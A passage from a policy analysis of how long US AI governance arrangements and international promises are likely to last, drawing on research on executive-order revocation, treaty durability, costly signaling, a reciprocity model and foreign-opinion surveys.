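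- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- also by 31 January, "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The 2023 commitments had no timetable like this one. None of its dates had passed when the White House published it, so the announcement is evidence of intentions. Hiring an auditor is at least easy to verify if companies name the firm, but the announcement does not say they must.

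The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could spend that month preparing or helping to write the standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be judging its own work. The wording on board committees is the softest, perhaps because independent directors are harder to recruit or reassign than staff.

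At the meeting, officials and companies also jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Accord has therefore already given the two sides a channel for discussing new risks, even though its text does not require companies to report to the government. Such a channel can be useful, but officials hear only what the companies choose to raise.

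### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice-chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a company for misleading consumers about its pledges. The vice president, the defense secretary and the treasury secretary are also members.

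The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will also consider what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, and the task force had not released it by early December.

Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that under its charter the Force will rely mainly on industry to manage risks. The Force will review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal powers. That could lead to better reporting by companies, but a recommendation for a new statutory duty seems unlikely. Clayton has said that the risk of not being first is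 high, and that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force, partly to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. Its tasks include providing guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If prosecutors were more lenient with companies that have working controls, the Accord would gain a modest legal incentive that its text lacks. The department has not said it will do this.

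The Force may not last long enough to assess whether companies keep their promises, because its report is due one day after the last of the Accord's current deadlines. The charter allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a government agency. Without either, the companies would be left to check their own compliance from February 2027, as they were after 2023.

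## How long earlier executive orders and international promises lasted

The arrangements with AI developers have been through only one change of president, which isn't enough to show how long such arrangements usually last. Some older executive orders and agreements have been through eight changes of party in the White House. Presidents leave most orders alone. Some informal promises to other countries have lasted for decades, but these mostly concerned things the government itself controlled.

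### What predicts the revocation of an executive order

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) used survival analysis to study when presidents revoked executive orders between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates the chance that an order will be revoked in a given year if it has lasted until then. It can include orders that are still in force and show whether a condition, such as a new president with different views, raises or lowers the risk of revocation.

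Thrower theorized that an executive order's lifespan depends partly on fixed features, such as which party controlled Congress when the president signed it, and partly on later politics. A president who faces an opposing Congress may sign more moderate orders, which successors have less reason to revoke. The data supported the theory.

Extending the data to January 2021 gives similar results. Presidents had revoked only about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 orders issued since 1937. Apart from ceremonial orders, such as those closing government offices for a holiday, orders had an average 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had controlled Congress.

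Biden's AI order does not fit this pattern especially well. He signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which should have made it slightly less likely to be revoked. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 while his party controlled both chambers, so by the same reasoning a Democratic successor would be slightly more likely to revoke it. These differences between averages are modest, and a campaign promise to repeal a particular order is much better evidence that it will be revoked.

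Whether an order lasts also depends on what it does. Orders that sold, moved or set aside government property or personnel were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term, probably because revoking them achieves less. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment. Most AI arrangements depend on continued work, which a new administration can stop, but a few of their results are permanent. The security flaws that OpenAI fixed after government testing, for instance, will stay fixed even if the testing ends.

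The revocation figures have two weaknesses as a guide to AI policy. First, many revocations only remove obsolete orders. In 1986, a single Reagan order revoked more than 360 others, nearly all of them obsolete. That order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and leaving it out weakens the main estimates. Second, the figures measure only whether an order's text survived. In 2009, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year, but the prison was still open when he left office eight years later, even though the order was still in force.

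Presidents can also change a policy by amending an order. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on Thrower's work, reports that presidents had altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They had revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders altered in more than one way. Presidents were less likely to alter orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress, or high public disapproval.

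But the old averages probably understate the risk to a recent order. According to the same manuscript, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he took office in 2017. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

An order may also survive because it creates supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a mathematical model in which a president's action strengthens the groups that benefit from it, and their influence reduces later opposition. The model fits the AI record fairly well, since developers had a reason to keep the testing agreements but none to defend the reporting duty.

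### Why the AI record cannot supply its own survival rate

If an arrangement has a 70% chance of surviving each change of party in the White House, it has a 49% chance of surviving two changes (0.7 × 0.7) and about a 12% chance of surviving six. A survival rate that sounds fairly high for one election should therefore not reassure a foreign government that wants a promise to last 20 years.

This calculation assumes that every arrangement is equally durable. Suppose half of all arrangements have a 90% chance of surviving each change of administration and the other half have a 50% chance. On average, 70% still survive the first change, but 53% survive two, because most of those that fail early are the fragile ones. Surviving one hostile administration is therefore some evidence that an arrangement will survive another. It is weaker evidence if the arrangement survived only because the new president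 had not noticed it or had no strong view on it.

The 70% figure is an illustration, because the AI record is too small to provide a reliable estimate. Of five arrangements from the Biden years, the activity behind three continued in some form: model testing, the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and the screening of DNA orders. The reporting duty and the Homeland Security advisory board ended. That is a survival rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95%. Squaring those limits puts the chance of surviving two changes between 2% and 90%.

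Even this very wide interval is too narrow, because the standard method treats the five outcomes as independent. But all five followed the election of one president, whose advisers reviewed most of them under the same policy. If that president had cared less about AI, or had lost the election, several of the outcomes might have changed together. The five arrangements under Trump are therefore closer to one observation than to five for predicting what the next new president will do.

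The count also depends on what survival means. Voluntary DNA screening is older than the federal framework, so the framework arguably deserves no credit for the screening's survival. Counting only documents still in force unchanged would lower the survival rate further, because officials rewrote both the testing agreements and the budget office's memoranda.

Two older orders add a little evidence from a change of party in the other direction, from Trump to Biden. Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, which Trump signed in February 2019, promoted research, access to government data and technical standards. Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, which he signed in December 2020, set principles for agencies and required them to list their uses of AI. Biden revoked many of Trump's orders but left both of these in force throughout his presidency, and his own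 AI order built on the 2020 order.

Adding these two would give five survivals out of seven, with an interval of about 29% to 96%. But they probably don't belong in the same count. Neither order contained requests or requirements for frontier developers, and both parties wanted more AI research and some control over how agencies used the technology. The inventories of agency uses have also been required by law since 2022.

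### Whether treaties last longer

A president can make promises to other countries in several legal forms. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. An executive agreement also binds the United States but does not need that vote. Some executive agreements rest on authority from Congress (congressional-executive agreements) and others on the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment is weaker because neither government treats it as legally binding.

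Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long treaties and congressional-executive agreements last. The study uses *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of international agreements, to track agreements the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, and counts an agreement as ended when it disappears from the list. Using survival analysis, Nyarko found that treaties were less likely than congressional-executive agreements to disappear in any given year, even after controlling for factors such as which president was in office.

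The political scientist Koremenos (2019) criticises using an agreement's lifespan to measure how committed the parties were. An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose. The START I nuclear treaty expired in December 2009 after its full 15-year term, and Nyarko's method counts this as an ending, just as it would count a withdrawal. Two countries that plan a five-year research project may be just as committed to it as two countries that sign a permanent extradition treaty.

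Selection is an even bigger problem, because presidents choose the legal form and may choose a weaker one for promises that are already likely to fail. A president whose deal lacks Senate support has a reason to avoid a treaty, and the same lack of support makes a successor more likely to abandon the deal. Treaties would then last longer even if the Senate's vote did nothing to hold later presidents to them. Nyarko controls for some political conditions, but it is hard to control for how much opposition a particular agreement would have met.

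A foreign government can still learn from a president's choice to seek Senate approval. Willingness to spend months persuading senators shows that the president values the promise and that it has support in both parties. Allies have sometimes asked the United States to turn long-standing executive agreements into treaties for this reason. They learn less from a refusal, since the Senate is slow and most American agreements avoid it. Nyarko counts 524 executive agreements from Obama's first term.

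Treaties do not always last either. Presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The Senate had approved all three, but it did not vote on leaving any of them.

Nyarko's comparison does not cover political commitments, and even the weaker agreements in it had some authority from Congress. A promise based on voluntary AI arrangements would usually have less support than that, so its survival rate can't be estimated from these results. The results are still some evidence that an agreement's legal form affects how long it lasts.

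### New leaders and old alliances

A change of leader seems to endanger alliances less in democracies than in other states. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. It tests whether countries were more likely to break off an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the previous leader. The study found that such changes were associated with more broken alliances in non-democracies, but found no effect in democracies.

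Leeds and Mattes (2022) later tested the pattern more broadly in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. They found support for it in alliances, United Nations votes and economic sanctions, but not in trade, where new leaders with different supporters changed policy in democracies too.

In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) gave two explanations for this stability. Leaders in democracies need so many votes that they usually share some supporters with their predecessors, and legislatures, courts and officials can block or slow a leader who wants to change course. For example, Trump often criticised NATO in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States remained a member.

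The second explanation gives little reason to expect AI arrangements to last. Most alliances are treaties, and many have the support of a legislature, a military bureaucracy and decades of joint planning. The next president could revoke Biden's AI order without facing any of these obstacles. The first explanation may apply better, since voters in both parties have reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons or cyberattacks. The exception for trade also suggests that the parts of AI policy that impose costs on particular businesses are less likely to last than national security testing, and this is roughly what happened after January 2025.

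Mattes warned that polarisation could end the historical pattern, especially if leaders want to undo what the other side has done regardless of their own supporters' interests.

### Five promises without a treaty

None of the five American promises in this table had a treaty in force or a law to implement it, but three have lasted more than 30 years.

| Promise | Form | Lifespan | Main reason it ended or lasted |
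|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea agreement with the Soviet Union, 1972 | Executive agreement | More than 50 years | Both navies wanted to avoid collisions |
| Missile-launch notification agreement with the Soviet Union, 1988 | Executive agreement | More than 35 years | Both sides feared mistaking a test for an attack |
| Moratorium on explosive nuclear tests, 1992 | National policy, after an initial law | More than 30 years, though now in doubt | The United States could maintain its weapons without explosions |
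| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Political commitment | About eight years | A dispute over secret uranium enrichment, under a more hostile administration |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Under three years of American participation | A new president opposed it |

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to organise an international consortium to build two nuclear reactors that were less suited to making weapons. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Many of them disliked the deal, and the administration had to ask Congress for the fuel money every year. Deliveries were often late, and the reactor project fell years behind.

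The framework lasted nearly two years after George W. Bush's inauguration. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments that winter, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The change of president probably made a compromise less likely, but North Korea's conduct also contributed to the collapse, and the framework might have failed even if it had been a treaty.

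The Iran deal is a much clearer case of a promise that failed because of an election. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate, where it would have fallen far short of the two-thirds vote needed to approve a treaty, and the State Department described it as a set of political commitments. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew from it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

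The Iran deal was easy to leave because Congress had written many of the sanctions into law, and Obama could only suspend them by signing waivers that expired after a few months. Trump had to keep renewing the waivers to stay in the deal, so an uninterested president would have let it lapse. The Incidents at Sea agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, so it would stay in place under a president who took no interest in it.

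The nuclear-test moratorium began in October 1992, when Congress passed a law that stopped explosive tests for nine months and restricted them after that. The law banned all tests from 1996 until another country tested, so the ban ended when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Clinton had meanwhile extended the moratorium on his own authority and signed a treaty banning all such tests, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Later presidents kept the moratorium anyway, and it has lasted through six changes of the president's party since 1992. The government spent heavily on computer simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, so its laboratories could keep certifying the weapons. The United States also had less to learn from new tests than its rivals did, because it had already carried out more than 1,000.

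The moratorium's present state is less certain. In October 2025, Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, his energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. No explosive test followed in the next few months, but other governments can no longer assume that the policy behind the moratorium still stands, and they may remember the announcement when they judge other American promises.

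### Who owned the information

The naval and missile agreements are the closest models for a promise to share information about AI, because both require regular communication between rivals. Under the 1972 agreement, warships keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. Each navy warns of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from both sides meet to review incidents. Under the 1988 agreement, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and target area of any long-range ballistic missile launch.

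Both agreements have survived bad relations as well as changes of president. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement. New START, which the Senate had approved, expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement has therefore outlasted it despite having a weaker legal form, probably because the notices take little effort and either side could stop sending them if the other did.

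In both agreements, the government owned what it disclosed. The president commands the ships and missiles, so he can order an officer to send the notice. No company has to agree or lose a trade secret. The weapons covered by the nuclear-test moratorium also belong to the government. A promise to warn another country about a dangerous AI model is different because the developer owns the model and can refuse voluntary testing.

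A government may struggle to keep a promise that depends on private companies, as happened with the Iran deal. The United States lifted many sanctions in January 2016, but large European banks still avoided Iranian business because they feared breaking the American sanctions that remained. Obama's officials could tell the banks what the law allowed but could not make them lend. Well before Trump withdrew from the deal, Iran complained that it was not getting the economic benefits it had expected.

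Factors other than ownership could also explain why some promises lasted and others failed. The failed promises gave money, fuel or sanctions relief to an adversary, which was unpopular in Congress. The successful ones mostly required restraint or a short message, and they were reciprocal and fairly easy to check. Five cases, chosen partly because they are well known, cannot separate these explanations. Still, a government needs the relevant information to keep a promise, however sincere it is, although owning that information does not guarantee that it will keep the promise.

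### How chemical plants came under an international promise

The United States has used a treaty and a statute to bind private chemical plants to an international promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspection of industrial sites that handle certain chemicals, since the same ingredients can be used to make a pesticide or a nerve agent. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department then wrote detailed rules for companies.

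Plants above certain thresholds must report on the listed chemicals they make or use and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body in The Hague. If an owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. The act set fines of up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. It also protects confidential business information from public release, although the government can give it to the organisation under the convention.

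The chemical industry's main trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and had helped negotiators design inspections its members could accept. American companies would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out. AI developers have no equivalent reason to accept foreign inspection, because no existing treaty would limit their exports if the United States did not join. The convention also came after decades of negotiation over a danger that governments had seen on battlefields. It would be harder to write a list of dangerous AI capabilities that stays useful for as long as a list of chemicals.

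US participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention has survived five changes of party in the White House. A president who wanted to end it would have to withdraw from a treaty that almost every country has joined, and would still need Congress to repeal the act that implements it. Inspections of American industrial plants began only in 2000, three years after the convention took effect, because the law and the rules were late. To limit what foreigners could learn, Congress let the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States.

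## When a foreign state has reason to believe a promise that can be withdrawn

An American promise about AI would usually have neither a treaty nor a statute behind it. A foreign state may still have good reason to act on such a promise, because the promise only has to last until the state has gained as much as it gives in return.

### Costs that make a promise believable

Any government can say it will share warnings about dangerous AI models, whether or not it means to, so a partner learns very little from the words alone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make his words more informative. He can sink costs, by spending something now that he will not get back, as when a government pays to mobilise troops. Or he can tie his hands, by arranging to suffer later if he does not follow through, usually because voters or legislators at home would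 punish him. The paper is mostly about threats and military commitments, but the logic also applies to promises of cooperation.

Sunk costs help a partner tell sincere leaders from insincere ones. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 units to a president who means to keep it and 2 to one who only wants the publicity. If making it costs 3 units, only the sincere president will do it. If it costs almost nothing, as with many executive orders, both will sign, and the partner learns nothing from the signature.

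But a sunk cost is evidence only about the president who pays it. The money is gone whether or not the United States keeps its promise, so it gives the next president no reason to keep it. Tying hands, which means creating a penalty for breaking the promise, can make it more credible if the successor would also face that penalty. Voters often won't punish a successor for breaking it. A new president who campaigned against a promise may please his supporters by breaking it, and may also change their views. Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* that an announcement of withdrawal works mainly as a cue to the leader's own supporters. She expects American withdrawals to weaken Republicans' support for specific forms of cooperation, while global public support stays largely intact.

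Something else therefore has to restrain the next president. Withdrawal might require Congress to repeal a law, deprive companies of something they value, or lead the partner to stop sending useful information. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves can both sink costs and tie hands. A joint AI testing laboratory could do the same. Building it would cost money now, and the United States would lose access to the partner's results if it left later.

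### Legal form and national interest

In *The President and International Commitments*, Martin (2003) argues that choosing a treaty over an executive agreement is a costly signal of an intention to comply, because a president who planned to ignore an agreement would have little reason to work for the Senate's approval. A partner could infer much less from the choice of a treaty if every agreement had to go through the Senate, since the president would have no easier option.

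The law professor Oona Hathaway argues that a congressional-executive agreement can be more durable than a treaty. A president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty, which ends any direct effect it had in American law. A congressional-executive agreement also rests on legislation, which a president cannot repeal, according to Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008). *Samsons or Methuselahs*, a commentary on Nyarko's study of how long agreements last, contrasts Hathaway's prediction with Martin's. The two arguments are compatible, since Martin's is about what a president intends and Hathaway's is about what a later president can undo. A treaty with its own statute, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, has both advantages.

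Other scholars doubt that legal form has much effect. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, describes theories in which cooperation merely reflects domestic politics and the distribution of power, and a country leaves a treaty because one of these has changed. Schmidt associates this view with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom and with Goldsmith and Posner. On this account, Washington will warn another country about a model that can attack banks if the warning serves American interests, for instance because American banks are exposed to the same attack. If warnings stop serving those interests, a treaty will not sustain them for long.

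A new president will keep a promise if the gain from leaving the arrangement is smaller than the penalty for leaving. Interests mostly determine the gain, and legal form can raise the penalty. Suppose a partner thinks the next president's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10 units, where a negative number means that he would rather keep the arrangement. With no penalty, the arrangement has a 50% chance of surviving. If a statute creates a penalty of 5 units, the chance rises to 75%. Legal form matters most when the next president has no strong view. The same statute cannot save the arrangement if he has promised voters to end it and would gain at least 6 units by doing so.

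### When reciprocating is worth the cost

A simple model shows how likely an American arrangement must be to survive for a partner to have reason to reciprocate. Suppose Washington offers a partner regular warnings about dangerous AI models, and the partner has to do something in return, such as set up a testing programme and share its results. The partner pays a one-off cost, C, and then gains 2 units a year for as long as the American arrangement lasts.

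The next inauguration is two years away, roughly the position of a government deciding at the end of 2026. The model assumes that the arrangement lasts until then and has a chance s of surviving the change of president. If it survives, it runs for another four years. The partner therefore gains 4 units before the inauguration and has a chance s of gaining 8 more:

Expected gain = (2 × 2) + s × (4 × 2) = 4 + 8s

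Reciprocating is worthwhile if 4 + 8s is greater than C, where C is what the state gives up by reciprocating. Equivalently, s must be greater than (C − 4) / 8. The arrangement therefore needs a better than 25% chance of survival if C is 6, and a better than 75% chance if C is 10.

| One-off cost to the partner | Chance of survival needed | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None; worth paying even if the arrangement ends at the inauguration | Staffing a hotline |
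| 6 | More than 25% | Adapting an existing testing programme |
| 10 | More than 75% | Revealing weaknesses in the partner's own AI systems |
| 13 | Not worth paying even at 100% | Giving up a line of AI development for years |

The costs in the table are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why a partner can sensibly accept one American offer and refuse another from the same president.

The record of the Biden-era AI arrangements is of limited help in choosing a value for s. Their survival rate of 60% would make the expected gain 8.8 units, which justifies a cost of 6 but not 10. But the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 15% to 95%, so the expected gain could be anywhere from 5.2 to 11.6 units. On these figures, a cautious government could accept a cost of 5 with some confidence, but it could not determine from the record whether to accept a cost of 6 or 10.

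The partner can expect to gain more if the arrangement starts early in a presidential term. If it starts just after an inauguration, the expected gain is 8 + 8s, where s is the chance that the arrangement survives the change of administration, so a partner with a cost of 10 breaks even when s is 25%. If it starts with one year left, the expected gain is 2 + 8s, and the same partner breaks even only if the arrangement is certain to survive. A government that spends the first three years of a term negotiating may therefore lose much of the benefit it was negotiating for.

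### Promises that suit revocable backing

A foreign state that trades the results of one test for similar US results hardly depends on the next president, because the two governments can finish the exchange within weeks. A later president who ends future exchanges still cannot take back what the foreign state has learned. The foreign state can reduce its risk further by asking the United States to share its results first.

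A hotline is also a good match, because it takes little to set up and either side can stop using it. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is roughly this kind of arrangement. If a new president abandons a hotline, the partner loses little as long as it has kept its other ways of finding out about incidents.

Partners can make some expensive promises safer by paying in instalments. If the partner in the model spreads a cost of 10 evenly over six years, it pays about 1.67 units a year and gains 2. It can stop paying when the Americans stop cooperating, so the deal is worthwhile however likely it is to survive. A shared testing programme might work this way, with each side funding its own staff every year. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds instalment costs to Fearon's list of ways a state can show it is serious, so regular payments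 might also make American promises more believable.

Instalments don't help with disclosures that a partner cannot reverse. A government might show American evaluators how to get past the safeguards on its own models, or tell them which of its computer networks it cannot defend. If relations then break down, it will have helped a possible adversary. Suppose the partner would lose 8 units in that case. Its expected gain falls from 4 + 8s to 4 + 8s − 8(1 − s), or 16s − 4. If disclosing means giving up 6 units at the start, the partner now needs a chance of survival above 62.5%, compared with 25% before.

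A revocable promise is least suited to an agreement that requires lasting restraint. The United States and another country might agree not to build a certain kind of autonomous weapon, or to slow the training of their most capable models. If the next president resumes the work, the other country cannot recover the time it lost by complying. It would need stronger backing for the American commitment, or checks frequent enough to let it resume its own work quickly.

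### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is cheating while the arrangement is in force. The United States could keep the hotline open but pass on only half of what it knows. If this halves the partner's gain to 1 unit a year, the total becomes 2 + 4s, which is no more than the 6 units the partner gives up, even if the arrangement is certain to survive the inauguration. The partner may find this cheating hard to notice, because a month without a warning looks the same whether nothing happened, the company did not tell Washington, or Washington did not tell the partner.

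The model also assumes that the current president will not change his mind, which the events of 2026 give little reason to expect. If there is a 20% chance that he ends the arrangement as soon as the partner has paid, the expected gain falls to 0.8 × (4 + 8s). The chance of survival must then be at least about 44% to justify a cost of 6, and a cost of 10 is never justified.

The partner also has some control over whether the arrangement survives. If it sends useful test results, the next president and American companies have a reason to keep the arrangement. The partner could then rationally offer somewhat more in return than the basic model allows, though it would be relying on a new administration to notice the benefit.

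### What surveys show about foreign opinion

The value of s depends on what a foreign government thinks American elections will change. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) tested whether thinking about American political divisions made British people trust the United States less. The online survey, run in October 2018, sampled 2,008 British adults, with quotas for sex, age and region. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that the two parties' supporters increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

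Reading about policy disagreement lowered support for joining the United States in future agreements by 0.18 points and confidence in the country as a future partner by 0.22 points. Trust in the United States to do what is right fell by a similar amount. These effects are small, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Respondents became about 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about mutual dislike between the parties had no statistically significant effect. This fits the idea that foreigners worry more about what the other party would do in office than about partisan hostility itself.

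Neither text had a statistically significant effect on views of existing commitments, such as whether the United States would defend Britain. Myrick concludes that polarization harms future partnerships more than current ones. Her evidence for this difference is weaker than it sounds, because the policy text lowered belief that the United States would defend Britain by 0.13 points, close to the significant 0.18-point effect on future agreements. But if she is right, polarization would harm new AI arrangements more than an old alliance like NATO.

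More recent work suggests that an election may not repair the damage. A 2026 article by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, finds that public polarization undermines trust in the United States whichever party controls the White House or Congress. Myrick, who has since written a book on the subject, argues in the Democracy Works podcast episode *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026) that swings between administrations make foreign policy unstable and erode the advantages democracies usually have in dealing with other countries. Mattes has given a similar warning.

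Chinese respondents reacted differently. For *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. Half of them read four screens about American polarization, with photographs and text adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The material had no significant effect on how assertive respondents thought China should be towards the United States, or on whether they expected the United States to become weaker or less active abroad. It also didn't make them less sure of their predictions about American policy, and both groups rated their confidence at about 75 to 80 out of 100 on average.

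The Chinese survey does not contradict the British one, because Myrick and Wang asked about assertiveness, not about making agreements. A respondent could want China to leave its policy unchanged and still have little trust in American agreements. The survey was also conducted when both American parties favoured a fairly tough policy on China, so respondents had some reason to expect continuity. They might answer differently about AI cooperation if one party supported it and the other opposed it.

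### From public opinion to government decisions

Public opinion is indirect evidence about governments, but Myrick gives reasons to take it seriously. Democratic leaders try to anticipate how voters will react, and voters choose leaders who share some of their views. She also cites research attributing differences between the public and elites largely to age, education and similar characteristics. The link is weaker in China, where officials sometimes respond to public opinion but voters cannot remove them. Myrick and Wang warn against inferring Chinese leaders' views from their survey.

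Surveys can show whether people connect American divisions with unreliability, and roughly how much public resistance a government might face if it signed an AI deal, but not whether a ministry would accept a particular deal. Officials can read the withdrawal clause, ask their intelligence services what Washington is likely to do, and weigh the risks against the benefits. A government that refuses American warnings may also miss something it needs, while a survey respondent loses nothing by calling the United States unreliable.

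Direct evidence from politicians is thinner. In a Stanford profile, *Featured Graduate Student Research*, Myrick says she also ran a survey experiment on 150 British Members of Parliament and again found that thinking about American polarization harmed views of the relationship. She does not report those results in her 2022 article. An experiment that split 150 people evenly into two groups would reliably detect only effects of at least nearly half a standard deviation, over twice as large as the ones she found among the public.

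The other half of Myrick and Wang's study examines official behaviour more directly, using a database of news events to track how eight rival governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, treated the United States after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. These governments became slightly more hostile towards the United States relative to other countries, but mostly in words, and the effect did not last beyond two weeks. This is some reassurance that American turmoil does not immediately invite aggression, but it does not show whether those governments became less willing to rely on American promises.

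### How states react when another country leaves a treaty

Schmidt's study measures what governments did after a country left an agreement. It covers 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010 and concentrates on 222 cases in which one country was the first to leave a treaty while the others stayed. Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar countries that had never joined the treaty, and measured each country's cooperation by how many treaties it ratified that the departing country had already joined.

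Over the seven years starting with the exit, remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than the comparison countries did. The estimate ranged from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% after four years. For a typical treaty with 25 other members, this means about 339 ratifications over the period instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty did not significantly change their behaviour. Exits by major powers and exits from treaties with many members had larger effects. Leaving an economic or security treaty reduced cooperation on other subjects more than leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did.

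These results fit poorly with a simple theory of reputation, in which every country that sees a broken commitment should become more cautious. They also count against the view that treaties merely reflect interests, since cooperation did not generally fall before the exit. Schmidt attributes the results to direct experience, because members feel let down, have to defend the treaty publicly and bear the consequences. Britain, which tested models jointly with the American institute, might therefore react more strongly to a broken AI arrangement than a government that only read about it.

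The effect is also small, which limits how much reputation can restrain a president. Countries that had just watched a partner leave a treaty still ratified more than 90% as many treaties as expected. A president who thinks an AI promise is against American interests is unlikely to keep it just to avoid a loss of that size. However, the study covers formal withdrawals from multilateral treaties and excludes informal agreements. The US government could let an AI arrangement lapse without announcing it, and the reaction might be weaker or slower.

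### Whether the next president inherits the reputation

A partner also has to decide whether to judge the president's record or the country's. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, studied this with two survey experiments, one about two unnamed countries and the other about a conflict between the United States and Iran, described in detail. Respondents learned whether a country had stood firm or backed down in an earlier crisis, and whether the same leader was still in power. If past behaviour affects predictions even after a change of leader, the country has a reputation of its own. If it has a larger effect when the leader is the same, the leader has a reputation too.

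Respondents drew large inferences about countries, and the effect specific to leaders was about half as large. If the country's record changed predictions by 20 percentage points, for example, keeping the same leader would add about 10. By this measure, roughly two-thirds of the inference would remain after a change of leader. Schmidt similarly found that leaving a treaty did about as much damage whether or not the departing country's leadership changed.

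Renshon and colleagues tested reputations for standing firm in a crisis, and people may judge reliability in keeping agreements differently. Some historians of crises also doubt that past actions matter much. Daryl Press, whom Renshon and colleagues cite, found that leaders judged an opponent's resolve by its power and interests at the time. A government assessing an AI promise would probably consider US power and interests too, and would have far more information than a survey respondent.

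In the experiments, the leader's own reputation also mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. An executive order is almost entirely under the president's control, so even several years of faithful cooperation under one president would be fairly weak evidence of how the next would act. The same record under a statute would be better evidence, because Congress and the agencies that carried it out would mostly still be there after the inauguration.

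## American promises to other states about AI and what stands behind them

The United States has made several promises to other governments about AI since 2023. No treaty or statute requires Washington to keep any of them. One ended after Trump returned to office, and his own officials suspended another about three months after he signed it.

| Promise | Form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue with China, November 2023 | Political commitment | One meeting, in May 2024; ended after the change of president |
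| Joint testing with Britain, April 2024 | Memorandum of understanding | Joint tests in 2024; both institutes have since changed their names |
| International network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Political commitment | Continues under a new name, with Britain coordinating |
| Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, September 2025 | Non-binding memorandum | Washington suspended it in December 2025 |
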